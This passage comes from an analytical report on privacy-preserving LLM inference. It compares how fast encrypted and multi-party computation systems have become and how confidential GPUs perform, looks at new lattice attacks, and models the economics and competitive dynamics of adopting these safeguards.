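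Zhang and colleagues report that, for the whole model, NEXUS is 42 times faster than BumbleBee, an MPC-based rival. Most of that speedup came from the four GPUs, which added a factor of 23. On a CPU, NEXUS was only 1.8 times faster than BumbleBee. Refinements between versions of the paper contributed little, cutting the CPU time from 1,103 seconds in the earlier version, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, to 857 seconds in the later one.

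Better packing accounts for most of the progress after that. THOR was 16 times faster than NEXUS on the same type of GPU, and *MOAI* then cut THOR's running time by a further 53% by removing more rotations. Newer GPUs help some designs more than others. Moving from an A100 to an RTX 5090 made TurboFHE 1.4 times faster and Terrazzo 4.3 times faster.

Other gains come from changing the model. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) replaces softmax with Gaussian kernels, which score two tokens by the distance between their vectors. The score always lies between 0 and 1, so the server doesn't have to find a maximum or divide, as it would with softmax. The paper also fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which does not update the large matrices. Its modified BERT performed about as well as the unencrypted version. Developers would have to retrain a finished model to get this speedup, whereas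 better packing works with the existing weights.

### A yearly rate

A yearly rate of improvement is only meaningful if the model, the hardware and the way of counting requests stay the same. BERT-Base on one A100 comes closest. NEXUS took 2.7 hours, or 9,720 seconds, and TurboFHE took 24.6 seconds in November 2026. Zhang and colleagues looked up their cloud prices in April 2024, which gives an approximate starting date and an interval of 2.6 years. If the inputs were equally long, the yearly improvement was

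(9,720 / 24.6)^(1/2.6) ≈ 10.

The time a user waits for one answer therefore fell about tenfold a year. For a provider that could already fill NEXUS's batches, the starting point is 149 GPU-seconds per input, and the same formula gives

(149 / 24.6)^(1/2.6) ≈ 2.

GPU time per request, which matters more for the provider's costs, only halved each year. Much of the tenfold rate comes from designers learning to serve one user without a batch. They can't repeat that gain, so it would be a mistake to extend the rate into the future.

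### Special-purpose chips

Most of the computing time in homomorphic encryption goes to arithmetic with very long polynomials, which general-purpose processors handle inefficiently. In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA selected teams led by Duality, Galois, Intel and SRI to build chips for this arithmetic under a programme called DPRIVE. The programme aimed to bring encrypted computation within a factor of ten of the speed of unencrypted computation.

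In early 2026, Intel showed Heracles, a working chip from the programme, and reported that it ran basic encrypted operations roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than a server CPU. This is impressive for a first chip, but comparing it with a CPU overstates its advantage, because the best software for homomorphic encryption already runs on GPUs. Basic operations also account for only part of a language model's running time. A chip with limited fast memory must also spend time moving evaluation keys and weights.

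Intel did not announce a price or a sales date when it presented Heracles, so a developer could not plan a service around it. Anyone can rent the GPUs used for the fastest language-model timings of 2026.

Those GPUs have already provided much of the speedup needed to meet DARPA's goal, if the baseline is unencrypted computation on an ordinary CPU. TurboFHE's run of Llama-3-8B on an H100 takes about 60 times as long as Jayashankar and colleagues' unencrypted run on a CPU, but about 3,000 times as long as an unencrypted run on a GPU. No commercial provider of large language models would use the CPU baseline.

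### Multi-party computation since 2017

In *SecureML* (2017), Mohassel and Zhang trained and ran small neural networks on data shared between two servers. Classifying one handwritten digit took about 4.9 seconds on a local network, nearly all of it in the offline phase. A year later, Gazelle, by Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, ran the same neural network in about 0.03 seconds. It used homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the rest.

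Transformers brought the times back up. Iron (2022) was an early two-party system for BERT-Base. Zhang and colleagues compared NEXUS with Iron and two successors, BOLT and BumbleBee, all using 32 processor threads. Their speedup factors imply approximate times for a 128-token input over a slow long-distance link:

| System | Time per input | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Iron (2022) | About 3.5 hours | About 285 GB |
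| BOLT (2024) | About 50 min | 60 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | About 26 min | About 9 GB |

Most of the improvement comes from sending less data. For the GELU function alone, traffic fell from 93 GB in Iron to 17 GB in BOLT and 3.3 GB in BumbleBee. BumbleBee also fills space in its ciphertexts that Iron left empty. BOLT still needs 10,509 rounds of messages, so with a delay of 80 milliseconds per round, waiting takes 14 of its 50 minutes. Zhang and colleagues put BOLT's cost at $5.44 for each token of a reply, compared with $0.05 for NEXUS on GPUs.

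Other systems became faster by requiring trust in more parties. PUMA (2023) spreads the computation over three servers and assumes that no two of them collude. On CPUs with a fast local connection, it produced one token from LLaMA-7B in about five minutes. Sigma (2024) uses two servers with A6000 GPUs and a trusted dealer, and ran Llama 2 13B in about 40 seconds, excluding the offline phase.

Sigma's time is seven to eight times shorter than PUMA's, a year later and on a model almost twice as large, but the two times are not directly comparable. Sigma's figure leaves out the large keys that a dealer must deliver, while PUMA has no dealer and no such keys. The same problem rules out a comparison with the 6.2 seconds that Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 for an 8-billion-parameter model. MPC has clearly become faster, but part of the apparent progress comes from moving work into the offline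 phase.

### From small enclaves to confidential GPUs

Intel introduced SGX on its processors in 2015, with 128 MB of protected memory for programs running in a secure area called an enclave. VGG16, a common image classifier of the time, has about 550 MB of weights, so the processor had to keep moving encrypted pieces of the model in and out of the enclave. In *Slalom* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh avoided this by masking the data and sending the matrix multiplications to an unprotected GPU, which raised throughput by a factor of 4 to 11 compared with running everything inside the enclave. Maverick later applied the same approach to language models.

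Intel's server processors from 2021 raised the limit on enclave memory to as much as 512 GB per processor, after Intel dropped the high-overhead protection against replayed memory. A large model could now fit in an enclave, but it still had to run on a CPU. In Jayashankar and colleagues' unencrypted tests, Llama-3-8B was 75 times slower on a CPU than on a GPU. A developer therefore lost much more speed by giving up the GPU than by encrypting memory.

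Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, supported confidential computing on the GPU itself, so developers no longer had to give up the GPU to use it. Zhu, Yin and colleagues at Phala tested the H100 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) and found an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries. For developers who needed a GPU, the effective slowdown fell from tens of times to a few per cent in one product generation. Homomorphic encryption and MPC have had no comparable improvement.

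Better software has since reduced the losses further, but operators have to keep adapting it, because each faster GPU raises the relative overhead again.

### Unencrypted models get cheaper too

Encrypted inference becomes more competitive only if it improves faster than unencrypted inference. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a widely used knowledge test fell 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. If encrypted inference had become 1,000 times cheaper in the same period, its price relative to unencrypted inference would have fallen by a factor of only 3.6.

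Encrypted systems share part of this gain. Much of the price drop came from smaller models that matched older, larger ones, and a smaller model also runs faster under encryption. Other savings are harder to transfer. Ordinary servers batch requests from many users together, which isn't possible under homomorphic encryption when each user has a separate key. Ordinary servers also save time by using 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, but a CKKS ciphertext needs a modulus of well over a thousand bits even when the model's numbers are that small.

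Mixture-of-experts models create a further difficulty because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and which ones they use depends on the token. A server that can't read the token can't determine which experts to run. The system must either reveal the choice to the server, which leaks information about the prompt; hide the choice, which adds overhead; or run all the experts. Running all of them in MiniMax-M2.7 would use more than 20 times as many parameters per token, on top of the slowdown from encryption.

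The models people want to run have also grown. Llama-3-8B has 30,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-20. Running ResNet-20 took about three hours in 2021 and 0.456 seconds on Jayashankar and colleagues' B200, a speedup of more than 20,000 times. Researchers used that progress to move to larger models, so a user of the current test model still waits a minute or more for one pass.

Researchers have at least become quicker to run new models under encryption. They ran ResNet-20 about six years after its publication, and NEXUS ran BERT about six years after Google released it. The NEXUS paper also included Llama-3-8B, within a year of its release. But Llama-3-8B was the smallest model in its family at the time, and the leading developers' products are far larger.

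### Better attacks would require larger parameters

Cryptographers choose the size of a ciphertext so that the best known attack would take too long. If someone finds a better attack, ciphertexts have to grow and computation slows down. For ring learning with errors, the problem that CKKS relies on, the security level is roughly proportional to

n / log₂ Q,

where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and Q is the modulus. The field's security standard from 2018 allows a modulus of up to 881 bits for n = 32,768, and Yu and colleagues use twice the coefficients with a modulus of 1,763 bits.

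If a new attack that runs on ordinary computers lowered the security level by a fifth, from 128 to about 102 bits, developers could restore it by shortening the modulus by a fifth, or about 350 bits. At 50 to 60 bits per level, this would remove six or seven levels. Bootstrapping in Cachemir would still need 15, so the model's own computation would have six or seven levels left instead of 13, and the server would bootstrap about twice as often. Bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer, so each layer would take about one and a half times as long. Doubling n would also restore security, but it would roughly double the time for a single user whose data doesn't fill the extra slots. Going by the rates above, an attack of this size would set the field back by about a year at most.

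Some systems have a smaller margin because they use sparse secret keys, in which most coefficients are zero. A sparse key reduces the computation needed for bootstrapping, since the message wraps around fewer times and a simpler polynomial can correct the wrapping. The error analysis in the NEXUS paper assumes a key with only 192 non-zero coefficients, but attacks in practice have recovered keys with far fewer. Saxena, Thieu and colleagues recovered keys with 9 to 11 non-zero coefficients in 28 to 36 hours, using the settings of Kyber, a key-exchange scheme based on a related problem. A more conventional attack recovered nothing in 1,100 hours.

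AI has also recently produced new theoretical attacks. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents an attack that ChatGPT derived when prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack runs on ordinary computers, and its running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. It applies most directly to keys made only of zeros and ones. According to the paper, it would overtake existing attacks only at astronomical problem sizes, so it gives designers no reason to change their parameters yet.

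### Anthropic's lattice papers and homomorphic encryption

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic published a more consequential result on 30 November 2026. Its unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm for quantum computers that attacks lattice problems with a particular algebraic structure. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Schemes based on ring learning with errors use structured lattices because they allow smaller keys and faster arithmetic.

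According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, the running time is about

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the polynomials (the same n as above) and k is the rank, the number of polynomials that make up each structured vector. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly than the exponential time of earlier attacks. The constants are enormous. CIRG calls the scale "galactic" and estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, and none against lattices without the special structure.

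CIRG's assessment deals with those standards and does not mention homomorphic encryption. But CKKS, as the NEXUS paper defines it, uses the same kind of polynomial ring as the attack, with the lowest possible rank. Its larger degree could also matter. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains its advantage at extremely large degrees, while the standards use only 256 to 1,024. CKKS typically uses 65,536. The standards for encryption and general-purpose signatures gain security by raising the rank, whereas homomorphic encryption normally gains it by raising the degree, and the new attack scales well with degree.

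This doesn't make CKKS easy to break. The computation the attack needs is a power of two whose exponent is proportional to (log₂ n)², where n is the degree. That square is 64 when n is 256 and 256 when n is 65,536, so at equal rank the attack should need even more computation against CKKS than against the standards. But Ryan notes that the modulus and the size of the noise also have a large effect, and CKKS uses a far larger modulus, so this comparison can't replace a proper estimate. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future.

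If an improved version of the attack became practical, larger parameters would help very little. Doubling the degree from 65,536 to 131,072 would raise (log₂ n)² only from 256 to 289, or 13%, whereas under the older attacks it roughly doubles the exponent if the modulus stays the same. Designers would probably have to change the structure of the scheme instead.

One option is to raise the rank. Before the papers appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He added in a later update, reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with a power of the rank, so the attack's effect on encryption depends strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. A rank-4 version of CKKS with the same overall dimension would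 store 10 coefficients for each encrypted number instead of 4, so data would take up two and a half times as much space. Key switching would also become slower.

The more cautious option is to abandon the structure, as Aaronson expects much of post-quantum cryptography to do. For key exchange, this means larger keys, which are inconvenient but tolerable. For homomorphic encryption, it would be far worse, because the structure also lets one ciphertext hold 32,768 numbers. In the simplest unstructured scheme of the same dimension, each encrypted number would need 65,537 coefficients, about 16,000 times as many as now, which would make today's encrypted language models impossible to run.

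Nobody needs to make that choice yet, because the attack requires a large quantum computer and much better constants. But a provider that receives encrypted prompts can store them and try to decrypt them later, so the risk depends on how long the data must stay secret. For example, a patient's genome could still be sensitive in twenty years, when a bank's transaction check may no longer matter.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses that they have not described publicly. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they write that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. This is mildly reassuring for homomorphic encryption, which relies on related mathematics, but the statement does not address the much larger degrees and moduli that homomorphic encryption uses.

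## How a slowdown becomes a price, and what competition does with it

For a developer that sells a model by the token, a slowdown mainly raises the cost of each token, because each GPU produces fewer tokens for the same rent. Whether the developer accepts that cost depends on how much revenue the protection brings in, and partly on what its rivals do.

### From throughput to cost per token

The cost of a token is the hourly price of the machine divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If a safeguard cuts throughput by a fraction t, then

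protected cost = plain cost / (1 − t) = s × plain cost,

where s is the slowdown measured by throughput. As an illustration, take a GPU that costs $3 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, so that a million tokens cost $0.30. Suppose the developer sells them for $0.50, which makes the cost 60% of the price.

| Throughput lost | Slowdown | Cost per million tokens | Margin at a price of $0.50 |
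|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.30 | 40% |
| 3% | 1.03 | $0.31 | 38% |
| 35% | 1.54 | $0.46 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | $3,000 | None (the cost is 6,000 times the price) |

An enclave typically reduces throughput by 3% with adapted software and by 35% with stock software on a single fast GPU, while homomorphic encryption typically reduces it by 99.99%. In this example, the margin disappears at a loss of 40%. A developer whose costs are 20% of its price would still have a 69% margin after losing 35% of its throughput. The same enclave can therefore be a minor expense for a company that sells an expensive model and unaffordable for one that resells an open model at a thin margin.

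Some published percentages are already cost increases. The larger of the two models that Wang and colleagues tested had an overhead of 21.1%, so its tokens cost 21.1% more. Using that figure as t in the formula would give an increase of 27%, which is too high.

A cloud company may also charge more for a confidential machine, which compounds the cost of the slowdown. A 10% higher rent and a 3% loss of speed would together raise the cost from $0.30 to $0.34. Chrapek and colleagues rented confidential and ordinary versions of the same H100 machine from Microsoft's Azure, but they report only the difference in speed, not in price. They also note that Nvidia offers confidential mode only on its recent data-centre GPUs, and that in 2025 it did not work when operators split one GPU among several small jobs. A developer that saves money by using older or shared GPUs would therefore have to pay for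 a larger machine than it needs.

### Fixed costs, scarce GPUs and waiting time

Protection also has costs that don't depend on the number of tokens. Engineers have to adapt the serving software, set up attestation and keep both working after every update. Suppose this costs $2 million a year. A provider with 100 of the GPUs in the example would pay 23 cents per million tokens for it, almost as much as it pays for the GPUs, while a provider with 10,000 would pay about 0.2 cents.

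Engineering can also reduce the running cost. Cutting the loss from 35% to 3% saves about 15 cents per million tokens, so a $2 million effort pays for itself once a provider has about 150 GPUs. A smaller provider would have to accept the slowdown or reuse another company's patches. The fixed cost also depends on the safeguard. Chrapek and colleagues note that enclaves that wrap a whole virtual machine run existing applications unchanged, while homomorphic encryption requires developers to modify them.

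When GPUs are scarce, a slowdown costs a developer more than the rent on the extra GPU time needed to offset it. A developer that can rent more machines makes up for a 3% slowdown with about 9 cents of extra GPU time per hour. If no machines are available, it has to turn customers away and loses 15 cents of revenue instead. The difference grows if the shortage pushes up the price of tokens.

Spending more does not fix every delay. Cachemir generates text at an estimated 97 seconds per token, almost 500 times more slowly than a person reads. Renting more GPUs would not close that gap, so Cachemir would be too slow for a live chatbot at any price.

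For work that can wait, price is the right measure. TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds to process 128 input tokens on one H100. At $3 an hour for the GPU, that costs about 8 cents, or roughly $600 per million tokens. This rate would be far too expensive for casual conversation, but a hospital might pay 8 cents to assess one patient's genetic risk.

### When protection pays for itself

A developer that cares only about profit should adopt a safeguard if

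R + K + L > (s − 1) · C + F.

All the terms are yearly amounts. R is the extra profit from new customers who want protection and existing ones who pay more for it. K is the profit from customers who would otherwise leave, and L is the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, for example from leaks, thefts and lawsuits. C is the ordinary cost of serving the protected traffic, and F is the fixed cost.

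Because C covers only protected traffic, a developer can limit the running cost by selling protection as a separate plan. The fixed cost stays the same, so the cost per customer is higher if few customers choose that plan.

Developers that earn money from reading prompts face another cost. According to heise's *Survey*, OpenAI introduced advertising in the United States in its chatbot's free version and cheapest paid plan, and later changed its US privacy policy to include advertising tracking. Such a provider would have to give up some of this revenue or find a way to choose the advertisements inside the enclave.

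L is hard to estimate. In a 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore cite evidence that a company's share price is more likely to fall after a security breach if the breach exposed confidential information. Early results for privacy breaches were less conclusive and pointed to a fall followed by a recovery. If share prices recover quickly after a leak, most of the case for protection has to come from R and K.

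### What people would pay for private AI

Consumers say they would pay quite a lot for privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how much each feature and each dollar of price changed the chance that someone would pick a plan, then divided the feature's effect by the dollar's effect to get the feature's value in dollars.

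| To avoid | Average value per month | Value for tasks that are not sensitive | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by people | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference |
| Use for training | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These amounts are large compared with the cost of an enclave. Suppose a subscriber uses 5 million tokens a month, which cost $1.50 at the example's rate. A 3% loss of throughput would add 5 cents, and a 35% loss would add 81 cents. Even the $2.97 for avoiding training would cover a slowdown by a factor of up to about 3, and the $11.20 would cover a factor of 8. Homomorphic encryption with a 10,000-fold slowdown would add $15,000.

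There are good reasons to discount Zou's figures. The choices were hypothetical, and the dollar values leave out the cases in which people chose neither plan. Only 18% of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. In the German survey that heise describes, people who pay for AI spent an average of 20 euros a month. Two-thirds of them gave access to stronger models as a reason, and some cited better data protection. Few of them seem likely to pay half as much again for privacy alone. But even a tenth of the $11.20 would cover the running cost of an enclave in this example.

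A bigger problem for encryption is that providers can meet the same demand with a promise. Zou's plans differed in policy, not in technology. A provider can pledge that no employee will read conversations, or offer zero data retention (a promise to delete prompts and answers after processing), without encrypting anything while the model runs. The premium a developer can charge for an enclave is therefore limited to the extra amount buyers will pay for proof instead of a promise.

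*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the value of proof, with real money. Its 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one personalised by AI worth 35. Personalisation carried a risk that their data would leak to a pricing algorithm, which would cost them 30 coins. Participants then bid for a perfectly reliable label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A rational bid was at most 15 coins (30 cents), the difference between the two baskets. The average bid was close to that limit, at 17.7 coins among those who had chosen personalisation and 13.6 among the others.

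However, a comparison group that faced a lottery with the same possible loss but no leak bid about as much. The participants were therefore paying mostly to avoid losing money, so their bids are weak evidence of how much they value privacy itself. The experiment also used a perfectly accurate label and an immediate loss, whereas attestations are imperfect and the losses from a real leak are delayed.

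The same experiment suggests that proof could bring in more customers even if they pay no premium. When participants knew the risk was exactly 30%, about half chose personalisation, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the lottery group still chose personalisation, but only 34% of those whose demographic data might leak did. If an attestation makes the danger seem less vague, its main benefit to a developer may be wider use. In an experiment with 1,989 Americans, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (*Demand for Conversational AI*) also found that privacy affects demand. Offering the service for free raised interest sharply, so a developer that charged for protection could lose some of the customers it hoped to attract.

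Businesses may care more than consumers, but none of these studies measured business demand. Chrapek and colleagues write that security concerns have led some companies to ban language models internally. If protection persuades such a company to lift its ban, the developer gains the profit from the whole contract, not just a premium.

### Two developers compete for the same buyers

Rivals affect both R and K. Suppose developers A and B each sell 100 trillion tokens a year at the prices above. Each earns $50 million in revenue and needs about 1,100 GPUs, which cost $30 million a year. Protecting all its traffic would cost each developer $2.9 million a year if throughput fell by 3% and $18.2 million if it fell by 35%. Both figures include $2 million in fixed costs.

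Suppose also that each developer makes $3 million of its profit from customers who would switch to its rival if only the rival offered protection. Another $2 million of profit would come from buyers who avoid AI services until someone offers protection. If both developers offer it, nobody switches and they share the new buyers equally. The table shows how each developer's yearly profit changes, with A's result first.

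| Who protects | With a 3% loss ($ million) | With a 35% loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | +2.1, −3.0 | −13.2, −3.0 |
| Both | −1.9, −1.9 | −17.2, −17.2 |

With a 3% loss, A does better by protecting its traffic, whatever B does. If B doesn't protect, A gains $2.1 million by protecting. If B does, A loses $1.9 million by protecting too and $3 million by not protecting. The same is true for B, so both adopt the safeguard, although both would earn more if neither did. Customers benefit, as they do from a price war. With a 35% loss, neither developer adopts the safeguard.

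In this example, a developer will adopt protection first if the total cost is below $5 million, and will follow a rival that has adopted it if the cost is below $4 million. Once the fixed cost is subtracted, these limits mean that both developers protect when the slowdown is below 1.07, only one does between 1.07 and 1.10, and neither does above 1.10. Better software that cut an enclave's slowdown from 1.18 to 1.03 would therefore move the market from neither developer protecting to both. Cutting the slowdown of homomorphic encryption from 10,000 to 3,000 would be an impressive technical advance, but neither developer would protect at either level.

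A legal requirement would remove the option of doing nothing. Both developers would have the same extra cost, so each could raise its price without losing customers to the other. Each would need to charge about 3 cents more per million tokens with a 3% loss, or 18 cents more with a 35% loss, before counting any profit from new buyers. Some customers might buy less at the higher price or move to a developer in a country without the requirement.

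A single large buyer can also change the outcome. Suppose a bank wants 20 trillion tokens a year and the developer protects only that traffic. Even with a 35% loss, the extra cost, including engineering, is $5.2 million, which the bank could cover by paying 76 cents per million tokens instead of 50. Once the bank has paid for the engineering, the developer can offer other customers the same protection for an extra 16 cents per million tokens.

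Some safeguards are of little use until many others adopt them. Anderson and Moore point out that if everyone waits for someone else to go first, nobody starts. They attribute the success of two older security technologies, SSH for remote logins and IPsec for network connections, to the benefit each company got from using them internally. A developer can also benefit from enclaves on its own, because they protect its weights on rented machines whatever its rivals do. But it needs a partner before it can offer anything that uses MPC between separate operators.

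### When buyers cannot see the protection

Unlike the buyers in the example so far, real buyers usually can't tell which developer protects their data, because a protected answer looks the same as an unprotected one. Zou found that about 60% of users did not even know whether their assistant trains on their conversations.

Anderson and Moore describe the result with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $2,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer no more than the average value, $1,500. At that price owners of good cars refuse to sell, which leaves mostly bad cars, and the price falls towards $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that security software has the same problem. Buyers have no reason to pay more for protection they can't measure, so sellers have little reason to provide it.

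Hidden quality also reverses the effect of competition. Suppose buyers cannot tell A from B, so nobody switches. Leaks become rarer with each developer that protects its traffic, and the public's greater trust in AI services brings each of the two $2 million in extra profit. With a 3% loss of throughput, the results are now:

| Who protects | A's profit ($ million) | B's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
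| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −0.9 | +2.0 |
| Both | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Both developers would benefit if both adopted the safeguard, but each does better by leaving it to the other, so neither adopts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse this kind of collective action problem. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability p, A should cooperate when

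p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Here a is A's profit if both cooperate, b if only A does, c if only B does, and d if neither does. In the example, the left side is $0.9 million lower than the right for every value of p, so A would refuse to cooperate even if it fully trusted B.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side, and a larger loss if nobody cooperates. In this example, a yearly fine of more than $0.9 million for unprotected services would be enough. Repeated dealings also help, because A can protect its traffic this year on the understanding that it will stop if B does not follow.

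The most direct solution is to let buyers see the difference, which would restore the earlier game, where competition favours protection. Attestation partly does this by identifying the software in the enclave. But somebody still has to check that the software does not copy prompts elsewhere, and most consumers will rely on an expert or a badge. An operator with a stolen signing key can also fake the attestation, as the attacks of 2025 showed.

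Security certifications can mislead. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those that one large company had certified. Dubious sites had more reason to buy a certificate, and honest companies could shop around for the easiest test. A label for confidential AI could mislead in the same way if providers choose and pay their own auditors. Business customers are better placed because they can hire someone to examine the software and write the result into a contract.

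### Harm that falls on other people

A developer may adopt too little protection even if its customers are perfectly informed, because some of the harm from weak protection falls on other people. If thieves copy a model's weights and use them for fraud or cyberattacks, the developer loses some business, but the victims bear much of the damage.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights from an unprotected machine, that the theft would cost the developer $50 million and everyone else $1 billion, and that an enclave would prevent it. The developer's expected saving is $0.5 million a year, which is less than the $2.9 million cost of protection. The expected saving for everyone, including the developer, is $10.5 million a year, so the enclave would be worth its cost to society. Homomorphic encryption would not prevent the theft, because it normally leaves the weights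 readable.

Legal liability can close this gap by making the developer pay for harm to others. In Anderson and Moore's banking example, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and blame the customer. British banks still spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had become careless about complaints. Liability therefore affects how well a company uses a safeguard as well as whether it buys one.

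Liability works less well for the largest harms. Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to rare disasters that would bankrupt it. It may also be hard to prove whose model an attacker used. For model weights that could do great damage, a requirement that applies before any theft is probably more effective than a lawsuit afterwards.

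### Do models of an AI race apply?

Many people expect competition to weaken safeguards because developers are racing each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of this argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's precaution level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

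Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its precaution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the level of precaution. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

precaution = μ / (e · n),

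up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) choose a precaution of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five rivals the chance is 80%. If the two rivals' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions. Information can make things worse: if the two bitter rivals know their capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

For cryptographic safeguards, the important quantity is μ, which measures the differences in capability between teams relative to how far a team falls behind by taking full precautions. A 3% slowdown sets a team back very little, so μ is large and even bitter rivals would accept it. A 10,000-fold slowdown sets a team back so far that no racing team would accept it. Competition therefore has the most effect on the adoption of safeguards with slowdowns between these extremes, such as a poorly configured enclave.

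The model is a poor fit for prompt privacy because it has one finish line and no customers, whereas developers sell tokens every day and can win back a customer they lost last month. Buyers may also pay for privacy, so a developer could gain an advantage by protecting prompts. Askell and colleagues also have doubts about race models. They acknowledge that later entrants to a market often do better than the first, and that AI development may be a race without an end. They add that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, and that treating companies as purely profit-driven is a worst case that could become self-fulfilling.

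Experimental evidence for racing behaviour is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their risk of a setback. Neither of the main preregistered hypotheses was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and a person's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. An exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. If companies behave the same way, one developer's decision to skip a safeguard could lead others to skip it too, but the players were individuals with no customers to lose.

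Race models fit better when the safeguard protects model weights and slows research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In the baseline, half goes to research on stronger models, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The race lasts 18 months, from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

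Gan's model does not include encryption, but its formula for arrival times gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown would delay a racing lab. If an enclave cut throughput for customers by 3%, and the lab made up the difference with computing power from research, it would finish about five days later. A 35% loss would delay it by about four months. If the lab instead ran its research inside enclaves, at the 13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured for training one model, the delay would be about three weeks.

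In Gan's baseline, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers its cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. Without the contest for commercial leadership, 0.0075 would be enough. At the racing lab's threshold, a five-day delay would have to lower the hazard by a little over 0.01, and a four-month delay by about 0.3. Protecting the weights might achieve the smaller of these two reductions if theft is a serious danger, but it is unlikely to achieve the larger one. These numbers depend on an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals, so the model doesn't account for what a lab would gain from buyers who insist on protection.

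Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because the others slow down only partly. Voluntary agreements may not be enough to create such a rule. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Askell and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement among operators of American nuclear power plants, whose industry body inspects its members and has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. If AI developers had a similar arrangement for securing model weights, a lab that accepted a three-week delay could be more confident that its rivals would accept it too.

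## What encryption of web traffic and devices shows about cost and adoption

If overhead determines whether companies adopt a safeguard, they should adopt it soon after the protection earns or saves them more than the overhead costs. Web companies, Netflix and phone makers have all faced this choice with encryption of data in transit or at rest, and the overhead and adoption dates are on record. Overhead clearly delayed adoption by Netflix and the makers of cheap phones, but most web pages stayed unencrypted for years after the overhead had almost disappeared.

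### HTTPS was cheap long before it was common

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Its encryption layer is called TLS, or SSL in older texts. When a browser connects, it and the server agree on a key in a step called the handshake, which requires the server to do a slow public-key calculation. After that, both sides encrypt what they send with a much faster cipher.

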